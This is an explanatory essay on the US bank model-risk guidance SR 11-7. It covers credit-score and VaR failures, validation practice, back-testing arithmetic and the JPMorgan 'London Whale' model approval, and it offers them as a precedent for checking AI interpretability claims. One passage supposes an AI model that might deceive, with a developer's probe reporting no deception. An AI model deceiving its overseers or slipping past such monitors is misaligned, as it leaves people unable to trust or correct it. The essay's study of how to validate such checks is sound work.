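# Bank Model Risk Guidance (SR 11-7) as a Precedent for Validating Interpretability Claims about AI Models

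## Bank models, bank examiners and interpretability claims: the background to 2011

Two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), jointly issued SR 11-7, the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, on 4 April 2011. It set out how banks should build, check and control the quantitative models they use to make many decisions. It dealt with model risk, the harm that can follow when people act on wrong model outputs or misuse correct ones. The regulators replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026.

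Some AI developers study what goes on inside their models, a field called interpretability, and offer their findings as evidence that a model is safe. Outsiders then have to decide how far to trust those findings. Bank regulators have dealt with that kind of decision since at least the 1990s, with much simpler models whose owners were just as keen to see them pass.

### Two bank models and how they go wrong

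The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model broadly as any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. It names two main sources of trouble. A model can contain errors that make its estimates inaccurate, or people can apply a sound model to the wrong task or misunderstand its limits.

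A credit score can suffer from both. The model takes facts about a loan applicant, such as past late payments, and returns a number. Its developers fit it to past borrowers whose loan outcomes are known, and the bank lends to applicants who score above some cutoff. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin to national banks, gives an example in which borrowers who score 200 have 60 good accounts for every bad one in the development data, but later only 30. The share of bad accounts at that score has therefore risen from about 1.6% to about 3.2%. If the odds fall in the same way at every score, the model still ranks applicants correctly, and developers often argue that a model that ranks risk is valid. A bank can keep using the model if it only wants to sort applicants, but it may be losing money if it set its interest rates by the old odds.

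OCC examiners had also found banks using scores on products, applicants or regions that the scores weren't developed for. In the bulletin's example, a bank applies a score developed for small-business loans under $250,000 to loans of $1 million. Elsewhere, staff overrode the score so often that it no longer had much effect on decisions. In another case, a bank sends a loan offer to everyone within a band of scores. The model predicts repayment about correctly for each group in the band, but total losses are far above the forecast because the weaker borrowers accept the offer much more often than the stronger ones.

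Relying on a score can also change what it measures. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, studied subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006 that lenders had packaged and sold to investors. As this practice spread, lenders had more reason to make loans that looked good on the characteristics they reported to investors, even when unreported facts pointed to a riskier borrower. A default model fitted to earlier loans could not account for this change.

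The other example is value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a trading portfolio should exceed only on a stated small share of days, such as 1 in 100. A common way to compute it is historical simulation, in which the bank calculates what its current positions would have gained or lost on each trading day of the past few years and ranks the results. With 500 past days, the fifth-worst result is roughly the 1% VaR. The estimate is easy to check because the actual profit or loss is known the next day.

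VaR models are easy to check, but the results can still be misjudged. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, examined daily figures from five large US banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Over the whole period, four of the five passed the simplest test: the share of days on which losses exceeded VaR was not statistically distinguishable from 1%. But almost all of those days fell after June 2007. Before then the rate was close to zero at most of the banks, partly because they counted fee income in their daily profits but left it out of the VaR. During the crisis it was 2.7% to 4% at three banks, and 5% and 10% at the other two. The banks used about three years of price history on average, so data from calm years kept the estimates low for months after markets had turned. A validator who looked only at the total count would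 have approved models that overstated risk before the crisis and greatly understated it during the crisis.

People also misuse VaR. The OCC's *Model Validation* (2000) observed that decision makers often mistake a risk estimate for the worst case. A 1% VaR doesn't show how large the loss will be on the one day in a hundred when it exceeds the VaR.

A lower VaR estimate lets a bank trade more, because banks use VaR to set internal trading limits and to calculate the capital that regulators require them to hold against trading losses. The OCC warned in 2000 that a modest change in an assumption about future interest-rate volatility could shrink a bank's estimated exposure or raise the estimated value of a position. Such a change could hide a trading loss or a broken limit, usually without senior managers noticing.

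### Who examines US banks, and with what force

Three federal agencies share bank supervision. The OCC supervises national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises the other state-chartered banks whose deposits it insures. State regulators also examine state-chartered banks, either jointly with the federal agency or alternating with it.

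The agencies do this through examiners, officials who inspect a bank from within and can call for records that outside investors don't see, including model documentation, internal audit reports and committee minutes. At the largest banks, teams of resident examiners work all year. Examiners rely on specialists for the mathematics. The OCC had a unit of PhD economists who examined the most complex models, and it said that a look at model validation had become part of every examination (OCC, 2000).

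Examiners do not normally rebuild a bank's models. In the OCC's *Comptroller Dugan Underscores Bank Responsibility for Model Validation* (2006), the agency's head, John Dugan, summarized the arrangement as "banks validate, and supervisors supervise". The bank has to show that its model works, and the examiner judges whether the bank checked it thoroughly enough. Dugan thought that banks and regulators both wanted models to work well, but he expected conflicts because a bank's private interests differ from a regulator's legal duties.

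An agency's power over a bad model depends on the instrument it uses. Guidance, such as SR 11-7, sets out what supervisors expect of banks but is not legally binding. A rule is binding and is also harder to undo, because the agency must typically give public notice and take comments first (see the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"*, 2026). A supervisory finding, formally a "matter requiring attention", is a confidential written demand that a particular bank fix a weakness. The bank's board hears of it, and examiners check the fix. A consent order is a public, legally binding order that the bank agrees to without a trial.

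The orders rest on a statute that lets the agencies act against an "unsafe or unsound practice". The agencies' notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists possible consequences including cease-and-desist orders, fines and the loss of deposit insurance. The same phrase gave guidance some indirect force. In its 2000 bulletin, the OCC wrote that managing risk with unvalidated models was potentially an unsafe and unsound practice. Ignoring the bulletin did not itself break the law, but examiners could use it to argue that a bank was operating imprudently.

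That argument has since become harder to make. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC adopted the rule in the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), which took effect on 2 November. Under the rule, an imprudent practice counts as unsafe or unsound only if it has materially harmed the bank's finances, is likely to do so, or presents a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. A supervisory finding requires somewhat less, either harm that examiners could reasonably expect or an actual violation of banking law. Lesser concerns are informal "supervisory observations", which the bank need not act on. The Federal Reserve has adopted similar standards, though only as guidance. Examiners had more discretion for nearly all the years in which SR 11-7 applied.

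### From checking models to controlling their use

The OCC issued its 1997 bulletin in response to problems examiners had already seen. Besides telling banks to compare predicted with actual defaults, the OCC asked for something closer to an explanation. If a variable in a credit score disadvantaged a group protected by fair-lending law, the agency would leave it unchallenged only if the variable was both statistically related to loan performance and had "an understandable relationship" to the applicant's creditworthiness.

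Three years later, in bulletin OCC 2000-16 of May 2000, the agency extended the approach to all computer-based financial models. The bulletin named three ways to validate a model: having independent reviewers examine its logic, comparing it with other models, and comparing its predictions with later events. For a simple model, the OCC recommended having someone else build an identical one from scratch, because two people working separately are unlikely to make exactly the same mistakes. It wanted banks to check models bought from vendors too, even if they had supposedly "met the market test", because banks that did check often found material errors. It also wanted an independent review of every later change to a model.

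The bulletin was less strict about independence. Validators should be "as independent as possible" from the people who built the model, and a small bank without the staff for this could have senior managers approve the model instead. Bad models persisted after the bulletins. In September 2001 an OCC official said examiners were finding more and more fundamentally flawed scores in fair-lending examinations, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *OCC Finds Growing Trend in Flawed Credit Score Models* (2001).

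In late 2007, during the financial crisis, supervisors from five countries asked managers at eleven large banks and securities firms what had worked and what had not. The Senior Supervisors Group published the findings in 2008 as *Observations on Risk Management Practices During the Recent Market Turbulence*. The largest losses came from securities built out of subprime mortgages, especially the "super-senior" slices, which would lose money only after every slice below them had failed. Firms that fared badly kept valuing these slices at or near full price while the underlying mortgages deteriorated, and some relied on the rating agencies' opinion instead of their own analysis. Some of the firms that fared better ordered their traders to sell part of their holdings to find out what buyers would pay.

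In a single quarter of 2007, firms reported between 2 and 16 days on which losses exceeded their VaR, where a 1% measure should produce fewer than one. Several firms' risk measures assigned zero net risk to a bond paired with insurance against its default, on the assumption that the two prices would keep moving together as they had in the past. The Senior Supervisors Group put as much weight on how people treated the numbers as on the flaws in them. The firms with larger losses tended to accept the output of their main risk system "mechanically", without testing it against other tools or expert judgment. This contrast with the other firms is suggestive at best, because the supervisors covered only eleven firms and drew mainly on conversations held while the crisis was still unfolding.

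The Senior Supervisors Group's follow-up a year and a half later, *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), suggests that firms' assessments of themselves can be unreliable. Supervisors asked twenty large firms to assess their own practices against the recommendations that had come out of the crisis. Most firms reported that they complied fully or partly with most of the recommendations, but the supervisors reviewed the answers and judged them, taken together, too positive. They also concluded that the people who brought in revenue clearly had more stature and influence than the people who controlled risk. With that imbalance, a validator who is independent on the organisation chart can still be overruled on important questions.

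None of this fitted well inside a bulletin about validation. When the OCC and the Federal Reserve replaced OCC 2000-16 in April 2011, they kept validation at the centre, added the development, use and governance of models, and demanded "effective challenge" by people with the standing to get a model changed. Neither agency named the crisis in its covering letter. The OCC's *Sound Practices for Model Risk Management* (2011) cites a decade of supervisory experience, the spread of models to more complex products, and new capital rules. Mark Levonian, the OCC's senior economist, was a little more direct in the press release from the OCC (2011). He said that most car accidents are the fault of the driver, and that many of the model problems of recent years had likewise come from improper use or weak governance rather than from the models themselves.

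### Interpretability claims

A bank's credit score may have a few dozen variables, and somebody chose each of them. A large AI model, by contrast, is a neural network that turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of arithmetic to produce new text. Training, rather than a programmer, determines the arithmetic. The developer can read every number without knowing what any of them stands for.

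For the comparison with banking, an interpretability claim is a statement about what an AI model represents or computes internally, offered as evidence about how the model will behave. A finding about how a network stores the names of cities is a scientific result, and it becomes an interpretability claim only when someone asks others to rely on it as evidence about the network's behavior.

Two tools that come up often are probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect some property. To build one for deception, they collect activations from cases where the model is being deceptive and cases where it is honest, and train the classifier to tell them apart. The probe can then score any new activation. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labeled examples to break the activations into many features,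 only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can name, and they usually choose the name by looking at the texts that activate the feature.

Suppose a developer is about to release a new model. It says that it has a probe that would reveal deception by the model, that it ran the probe throughout testing, and that the probe found none. The last claim is reassuring only if the first is true, because a probe that cannot detect deception will also find none. The probe fits the Federal Reserve's definition of a model, since it turns input data into a quantitative estimate, and it can fail in both of the ways that bank models do. It can be wrong, or it can work well on the examples its builders chose while the developer relies on it for something else. The developer also has a commercial interest in releasing the new model.

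Such a claim, like a bank's model, comes from the party that gains when others accept it. What did banking learn about checking it?

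## 2011: What the guidance asked banks to do

SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), is 21 pages long and contains no formulas. Most of its instructions use the word "should", and almost the only fixed number is the maximum of one year between reviews of a model. The agencies expected a large bank with many complex models to do far more than a community bank with a few simple ones, but they left each bank to work out how much more. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), a nearly identical text for the banks it supervises, does not normally apply to institutions with less than $1 billion in assets.

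### What counts as a model

The Federal Reserve and OCC divided a model into three components. In a credit scoring model, the input component supplies the applicant's record and the developers' assumptions, the processing component turns them into a number, and the reporting component presents that number to a loan officer in a usable form. Banks had to validate all three, because a correct formula can still mislead people if the data are out of date or the report omits the estimate's uncertainty. The agencies recommended reports that show a range of estimates under different inputs and assumptions. They noted that decision makers and modelers often come from different backgrounds and may interpret the same report differently.

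The definition also covers methods whose inputs are partly or wholly expert opinion, as long as the output is a number. A spreadsheet in which a manager scores borrowers from one to ten would count. The agencies considered homemade spreadsheets and databases especially prone to model risk.

Model risk has two sources, error and misuse. Errors can enter anywhere from the choice of theory to the computer code, and sometimes come from shortcuts taken to make a hard calculation manageable. Misuse can be deliberate, as when a bank applies an existing model to a new market, or it can go unnoticed, as when customers or markets change and the bank keeps using the model as before.

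The agencies also asked banks to look at their models together. Several models that share a data source or an assumption can fail at the same time, and a bank that validates them one by one may miss that risk.

### Effective challenge

The agencies' guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get the model changed. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence, and a reviewer who lacks any one of these is of little use.

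The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted models to be criticized by people outside the business line as well as by the managers who use them, because the people who know a model best often have the wrong incentives. A manager whose results suffer because of a model has good reason to question its assumptions, and this forces the developers to justify them. But managers seldom complain about errors in their favor. For example, a trader whose VaR comes out too low can trade more and gains nothing by reporting the error. Managers also focus on whatever affects their own pay, and they may take good results as proof that the model is sound. For validators, the agencies suggested tying pay and appraisals to the quality of their reviews.

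Competence means skill in modeling and familiarity with the business that uses the model. Without it, even a motivated reviewer has to depend on the developer's account. The agencies considered the developer an important but not objective source of information, and they did not want validators to rely on the developer alone.

In 2011 the agencies asked banks to give validators explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate their findings, and to have them report to someone senior enough to get problems fixed. If a reviewer lacks influence, the bank can keep using a model even after the reviewer has precisely described a flaw in it. Supervisors had already found in 2009 that risk managers lacked influence.

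The agencies were less rigid about independence. Validators should generally have no part in developing or using the model and no stake in its passing. But the agencies saw independence as a way to get the incentives right, and wrote that it should be "judged by actions and outcomes", since validators with separate reporting lines may still defer to the trading desk. Developers and users are sometimes the best people to run a particular test, so the agencies let them do so if an independent party critically reviewed the work and added tests of its own.

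The agencies suggested judging a validation process by the clarity of its documentation, the problems reviewers had found and what management had done about them. As evidence that validators had influence, they pointed to a pattern of cases in which the bank had changed a model, or restricted its use, because of a validation. This is fairly strong evidence because such changes take time and may reduce a business unit's profits, so a bank is unlikely to make many of them for show. A record with no changes is much harder to interpret. If validators have approved fifty models without a single change, either the models were very good or the validators had no influence. Counting changes is not enough, because a bank could make many trivial ones. Somebody still has to read the findings to see whether they mattered.

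The 2026 text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, kept effective challenge in much the same form.

### Conceptual soundness

Validation had three core elements in 2011: an evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. Conceptual soundness concerns the reasons for a model's design, so a bank can evaluate it before the model makes any live predictions.

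Validators start from what the Federal Reserve and OCC called developmental evidence, the record developers should keep of the model's purpose, theory, data and mathematics, and of the tests they ran. Validators judge the quality of this evidence and do further analysis where needed. They check whether the data represent the bank's own customers or markets, which matters most when the bank bought the data or is entering a new business. If the developers used a stand-in for something they could not measure directly, they should have said so and justified the choice. Validators should also compare the model with alternative theories and approaches, because a design that looks reasonable on its own may be worse than an alternative.

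Next, validators run a sensitivity analysis, in which they make small changes to the inputs and check that the output moves by about as much as they expect. Suppose one more late payment lowers most applicants' credit scores by 10 points, but lowers the scores of those who moved house in the past year by 150. The larger drop might be justified, or it might mean the model is unstable. A validator who changed only one input at a time could miss this, so the agencies recommended changing several at once. Stress tests use extreme values to find where the model stops working. Management should have a plan for acting on the results of these tests, whether by altering the model, relying on it less, limiting its use or developing a new approach.

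Developers make many judgments that no test can settle, and for these the agencies wanted validators to check consistency with published research and sound industry practice. This check gives some protection against eccentric designs but little against a mistake that most of the industry is making. The two standards can also conflict. Historical simulation was the most common way for banks to compute VaR in the 2000s, and three of the five banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied used the standard version of it. Academic papers had been criticizing the method since at least 2001. A validator in 2006 would have found that the method matched industry practice but conflicted with a good deal of published research.

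### Ongoing monitoring

A model that was sound when the bank approved it may not stay sound, so monitoring begins when the model goes into use. Part of monitoring is routine checking, which the agencies called process verification. Staff confirm that incoming data are still accurate and complete, that only approved people can alter the code, and that the system logs every change.

The Federal Reserve and OCC also asked banks to study overrides, cases where someone ignores, alters or reverses a model's output. An override means an expert's judgment differed from the model's output, and the later outcome often shows which was right. If a loan officer approves applicants whose scores would have disqualified them, the bank can track whether they repay. A high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improve on the model's output, suggests that the model needs revision.

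Benchmarking compares the model with an alternative model or data source. For loans, the benchmark might be a vendor's model or data from a credit bureau. For a complicated derivative, it might be a more accurate pricing model that takes too long to run every day. When the two disagree, the bank should find out why, but the disagreement does not show which is wrong. The agencies counted agreement as evidence in the model's favor but warned that it could give a bank "a false degree of comfort".

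They did not explain the warning at length. The obvious danger is that two models that share data, assumptions or methods are likely to be wrong together. O'Brien and Szerszen, for example, computed alternative VaR figures for each of their five banks from the bank's own record of daily profits and losses, including one set that used historical simulation. During the financial crisis, losses exceeded the historical simulation figures much more than 1% of the time at every bank, and at three of the banks about as often as they exceeded the bank's own VaR. The excess losses also came in clusters. A validator at one of those three banks who used this benchmark would have found that it roughly agreed with the bank's model, even though both were failing.

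Another set of figures used GARCH, a statistical method that forecasts the next day's volatility from recent volatility and so reacts faster when market conditions change. Losses still exceeded these figures too often during the crisis, but less often than with historical simulation, and the days when they did were not clustered. Such a benchmark is much more informative because it does not necessarily fail when the model under review does.

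### Outcomes analysis

Outcomes analysis compares what the model predicted with what happened. The appropriate comparison depends on how the model is used, such as whether a bank uses a credit score only to sort applicants or also to set interest rates. Since every test has weaknesses, the Federal Reserve and OCC asked for several. When a bank adjusts a model, it should run the old and new versions in parallel and compare both with actual outcomes. If the new version does no better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the old one.

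Back-testing is a stricter form of outcomes analysis. The bank compares the model's forecasts with actual outcomes from a period not used to develop the model, at intervals that match the forecast. For example, it compares a one-day VaR with each day's result. Developers often hold back part of their data and test the model on it. The agencies considered this an important part of development but not a substitute for back-testing. The held-back data usually come from the same years as the rest, so this test can't show how the model performs when conditions change.

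A bank that uses a model to predict losses over ten years has to wait ten years for the outcomes before it can complete one full test. For models with such long forecasts, the agencies asked banks to add early-warning measures that start soon after the model goes into use, and to still do the full back-test once the data exist.

### A back-test with numbers

SR 11-7 sets no pass mark for any model, but the capital rules already had a pass mark of sorts for VaR. The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, introduced it in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The Committee told supervisors to count exceptions, the days in the past year on which a bank's trading loss exceeded its VaR.

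A year has about 250 trading days. If a 99% VaR model is accurate, each day has a 1% chance of an exception, and the expected number is 250 × 0.01 = 2.5. If the days are also independent of each other, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The chance of none at all is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%. Adding up the terms from ten upward gives 0.025%, or about one in 4,000, which becomes 0.03% after rounding. Ten exceptions in a year are therefore strong evidence against the model.

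A low number of exceptions is much weaker evidence in a model's favor. Suppose a bank's VaR covers only 97% of days. It would average 7.5 exceptions a year, but the formula with 0.03 in place of 0.01 gives a 12.8% chance of four or fewer, so a model with three times the intended failure rate will look normal in about one year in eight.

The table uses probabilities from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* to give the chances for several true levels of coverage. The last column shows the US penalty described in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). Banks multiply their VaR by this number when calculating how much capital they must hold.

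| Exceptions in 250 days | True coverage 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% | US capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer (green zone) | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% | 3.00 |
| 5 to 9 (yellow zone) | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% | 19.0% | 3.40 to 3.85 |
| 10 or more (red zone) | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% | 80.5% | 4.00 |

The Basel Committee showed that the difference between 97% and 99% coverage matters. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a 99% VaR lies 2.33 standard deviations below the average and a 97% VaR only 1.88. A bank whose 99% VaR model actually covers only 97% of days is therefore underestimating its VaR by about a fifth.

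No single cutoff works well with so little data. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 10.8% of the accurate ones. If they rejected only those with seven or more, they would reject 1.4% of accurate models but accept 37.5% of models with 97% coverage. The Committee therefore created the yellow zone for exception counts that could come from either a good model or a bad one. In that zone, a bank's multiplier should normally go up unless the bank can show that its model is fundamentally sound, for instance by tracing each exception to its cause. Putting the burden of proof on the bank is sensible when the test is inconclusive, because the bank has the information and a supervisor who had to prove the fault would usually fail.

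More data would help a great deal. Over 1,000 days, an accurate model should produce about 10 exceptions and a 97% model about 30. A test that rejected models with 18 or more exceptions would then reject fewer than 2% of accurate models and pass fewer than 1% of the 97% models. But 1,000 trading days is four years, and the bank will probably have changed its model by then.

Testing forecasts of rarer events takes still more data. If a bank's losses should exceed its VaR on only one day in 1,000 but actually do so five times as often, the bank will still see no exceptions in about 29% of years. A daily VaR model yields about 250 outcomes a year, whereas a model that forecasts a bank's total loan losses once a year would take 250 years to yield as many.

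This arithmetic assumes that exceptions are independent, but they often cluster, as they did at the five banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied. In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to count exceptions and also to check whether they cluster and whether the model correctly estimates other points in the distribution of losses.

Clustering also makes a high count harder to interpret. In the first quarter of 2020, as the pandemic hit markets, the nine most systemically important US banks averaged 6.3 exceptions each. US regulators thought the market might be to blame rather than the models. They first capped the multipliers and later excluded every exception between 6 and 27 March, which spared the banks $3.3 billion in extra capital requirements. Abboud and colleagues, who worked at the Federal Reserve, ran several standard VaR models on simple portfolios and found support for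 the regulators' view. On a mix of stocks and bonds, even the best model had 6 exceptions, so the banks could hardly have done better with the standard alternatives. This doesn't establish that their models were good enough, because the comparison is itself a benchmark and every model in it relied on past prices.

Supervisors still use the count of exceptions. *Bank of America, Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers* (Buttle, 2026) reported that exceptions at US banks more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026.

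### What happens when a model fails or nobody can test it

Under SR 11-7, a bank whose validators find significant deficiencies in a model should stop using it until the bank has fixed them, or use it only under very tight constraints. If the deficiencies are too deep to fix within the model's framework, the bank should reject the model. If the outcomes of a model already in use keep falling outside the limits the bank has set, the bank has reason to adjust or rebuild it, and someone independent should review the adjustment.

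Validators sometimes cannot reach a verdict on a model because there is too little data or nobody can observe the relevant prices. The Federal Reserve and OCC let banks use such models if they documented the gap, told the model's users and senior managers about it, and reduced the risk through compensating controls, such as limiting how much business could depend on the model or requiring a second method alongside it. The agencies had in mind particularly new models, as well as old models in new applications. This permission is practical because banks have to price new products before those products have a track record. But it also means a bank can keep relying on an unvalidated model for as long as the controls satisfy its managers and examiners.

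The agencies were skeptical of safety margins, a common control. They pointed out that an extreme value from a badly estimated distribution may not be cautious. For example, a bank that distrusts its 1% VaR could use the worst of its past 500 days instead of the fifth-worst, but if all 500 days were calm, the new figure would still be far too low. The agencies wanted banks that claimed to be conservative to define and measure that conservatism. They also worried that a margin could become an excuse for not improving the model, and that users would start to discount the output if the margin was too large.

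Banks buy many of their models from vendors, who often keep the code secret. A bank still had to validate its own use of these models. It was expected to get evidence from the vendor about how the model worked, what data went into it, how it had performed in tests and where it was likely to fail. Where the bank could not see inside the model, it was to rely more on sensitivity analysis, benchmarking and comparing predictions with its own customers' outcomes. These methods examine only the model's behavior. They can reveal many problems, but only on inputs that someone thinks to try or that happen to come up, and the evidence about the design comes from a company that wants to sell the model. The agencies also told banks to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible and to plan for the possibility that the vendor would disappear.

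A bank could also hire outsiders to do the validation, but it still needed someone on its own staff who could understand and evaluate their work.

### Reviews, records and internal audit

The Federal Reserve and OCC asked banks to review every model at least once a year, but the review could simply confirm that earlier validation work was still adequate. They considered it good practice to repeat the full validation at a fixed interval, which each bank could choose. They also asked banks to validate material changes to a model before using the new version.

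The guidance also asked each bank to keep an inventory of all its models, including those in development and those recently retired. Each entry should state the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, whether it is working properly, who is responsible for it and when validators last examined it. Listing the inputs is also useful, because they often come from other models. If a model that forecasts house prices turns out to be wrong, the bank can then find every mortgage model that depends on it. The guidance allowed control staff to let a business use a model before validation was complete, but only temporarily, with a deadline and limits on its use.

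Documentation had to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works, what it assumes and what its limits are. The agencies recognized that developers who know a model well may see little point in writing this down, and told banks to give them an incentive to do so. Validators and examiners cannot evaluate a design choice that nobody recorded. However, the duty to document later produced a lot of paperwork of doubtful value.

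Internal audit, the department that checks a bank's other controls and reports to the board, had to check the validators, not validate the models again. Auditors were to confirm that the inventory was complete, that validations happened on time and that limits on a model's use were working. They also had to judge whether the validators were objective and competent, with enough standing in the bank and the right incentives to report what they found. Any auditor who had helped validate a model could not help assess the overall system.

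## 2012 to 2013: The JPMorgan trading loss and a model approval that failed

Nine months after SR 11-7 came out, JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, approved a new VaR model for its Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested about $350 billion of surplus deposits. The CIO's holdings included the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, a collection of credit derivatives. These work much like insurance on corporate debt, with one side paying a regular premium and the other covering the loss if borrowers default. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012. The press called its main trader the "London Whale" because his positions were so large.

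Most public knowledge of the episode comes from two investigations, as Valerian (2017) points out. The fuller account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a bipartisan staff report that draws on nearly 90,000 documents. The other is a report by a task force of the bank's managers. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, called the task force report an inside job and noted how gently it treated the chief executive, Jamie Dimon. The report is more credible on the model, because there the task force was admitting the bank's own failures. But the Senate staff took some technical details from the task force, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

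### Why the traders wanted a new model

In 2011 the bank told the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier assets more heavily and determines how much capital a bank must hold. The most direct way to do this is to hold fewer risky positions. On 22 December Javier Martin-Artajo, who ran the CIO's credit and equity trading, emailed his superior, Ina Drew, a plan for a $13 billion cut. In the email, which the Subcommittee obtained, he attributed $7 billion of the cut to model changes and only $2 billion to what he called "trading reduction". The new VaR model accounted for just $0.5 billion.

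In January, the CIO had a VaR limit of $95 million and the whole bank had one of $125 million. Both limits used 95% VaR, a level that losses should exceed on about one day in 20. The CIO's purchases of default protection pushed it over its limit on 16 January and also pushed the bank over the bankwide limit. The bankwide breach lasted four days, and notices of it went to Dimon. The CIO's chief risk officer wrote that the most important remedy was a new model, which would cut the VaR by 44%, to $57 million. On 23 January, Dimon and the bank's chief risk officer raised the bankwide limit to $140 million until the end of the month, to allow time for the new model. The Subcommittee found no significant step to reduce VaR other than the new model.

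The CIO did have an argument for changing the model. Patrick Hagan, the analyst who built the new one, told the Subcommittee that losses should have exceeded the bank's 95% VaR on about 5 days in 100, but had not done so once in the previous year. If such losses are independent from day to day, an accurate model would go a full year without one less than once in 300,000 years, so the old figures were probably too high for that year. But one quiet year is weak evidence of how a model will perform in a worse one, as the banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied found out in the crisis. The count also covered the whole bank, which makes it weak evidence about one portfolio of credit derivatives.

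### How the model passed review

A member of the CIO's risk staff had designed the old model. Hagan, who designed the new one, worked with the traders and reported to Martin-Artajo. He had a doctorate in applied mathematics but had never designed a VaR model before, and he told the Subcommittee that he felt "rushed" during the two months he spent on it. He had expected its figures to be higher than the old model's, and he couldn't say exactly why they were lower because he had never fully understood the old model. JPMorgan said it was somewhat unusual for a business unit's employee to design the unit's own risk model, but that doing so did not break bank policy.

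The Model Review Group, part of the bank's risk division, was responsible for validating the model. It found mathematical and operational problems and asked the developers for plans to fix them, with completion dates. One problem was that staff calculated VaR by copying data into spreadsheets by hand, which the group called "error prone". It wanted the CIO to automate the calculation. Nobody set the dates or checked on progress, and the CIO never completed the plans. The OCC later concluded that the CIO should have done this work before using the model.

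JPMorgan normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months. This time the Model Review Group did not compare their results at all, according to task force findings that Calleam, a consultancy, reproduces. A comparison would have required someone to explain why the two models disagreed so much. The group reasoned that the new model should be more accurate because it was more sophisticated, but the review was supposed to check whether it was. The group relied mainly on the model's methodology and on test results from the CIO, and did little back-testing because the CIO lacked the data.

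On 23 January Martin-Artajo told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The task force found some evidence that the reviewers hurried as a result and became more willing to overlook operational flaws. On 27 January, bank and CIO staff agreed by email to start using the model before the review was complete if the January tests looked all right. The bank approved the model on 30 January and applied it to figures from 27 January onward.

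The CIO's reported VaR immediately fell by half. The table gives both models' figures, which the Subcommittee compiled from the bank's data and public filings.

| Period in 2012 | VaR under the old model | VaR under the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | $132 million | $66 million |
| 6 April | $192 million | $68 million |
| First quarter, as published | $129 million (May filing) | $67 million (April filing) |

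JPMorgan did not set the deadline that SR 11-7 called for when a model goes into use before validation is complete. It also loosened the CIO's VaR limit in practice, because the model halved the measured risk of the same positions, so a $95 million limit allowed roughly what a $190 million limit would have allowed before. Someone had recommended lowering the limit to $70 million at the same time, but the bank left it unchanged while it reviewed all the CIO's limits, and Drew told the Subcommittee that "everything can't happen at once".

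### The spreadsheet error

Hagan ran the model himself and often spent hours entering the day's data. The task force found that people frequently changed the formulas and code without adequate controls. The model also contained a component that the Model Review Group had never tested or approved.

The best-known fault was a formula error that lowered the VaR, as Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported. The spreadsheet calculated relative changes in correlation estimates and in hazard rates, which express how likely a borrower is to default within a short period. Hagan had meant it to subtract the old rate from the new one and divide the difference by their average, but it divided by their sum, according to the task force report as quoted on the blog Rik Green Investor Forum (2013).

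Suppose a rate rises from 100 to 110. The intended calculation is

(110 − 100) ÷ 105 = 9.5%

but the spreadsheet calculated

(110 − 100) ÷ 210 = 4.8%

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the error halved every change. This also halved measured volatility, which depends on the size of those changes. In a portfolio whose value moves in proportion to these rates, every simulated gain and loss would shrink by half, and so would the VaR.

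The task force, as the Subcommittee quotes it, was slightly more cautious, writing that the mistake had probably halved measured volatility and reduced the VaR. The error may explain much of the initial drop, but by 6 April the new model's figure was about 65% below the old one's, which suggests that other differences between the models also mattered.

A reviewer could have found the error by entering 100 and 110 into the spreadsheet and checking the result by hand. But the Model Review Group concentrated on the methodology, and a formula that is correct on paper can be entered incorrectly in a spreadsheet. This is why SR 11-7 had asked banks to check the code as well as the theory.

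### A cause of the loss or a cover for it

With the VaR limit no longer constraining them, the traders sold large amounts of default protection. The net face amount of the portfolio's contracts rose from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March. The CIO did not exceed its VaR limit again while the new model was in use. The bank returned to the old model in May, when it announced a $2 billion loss.

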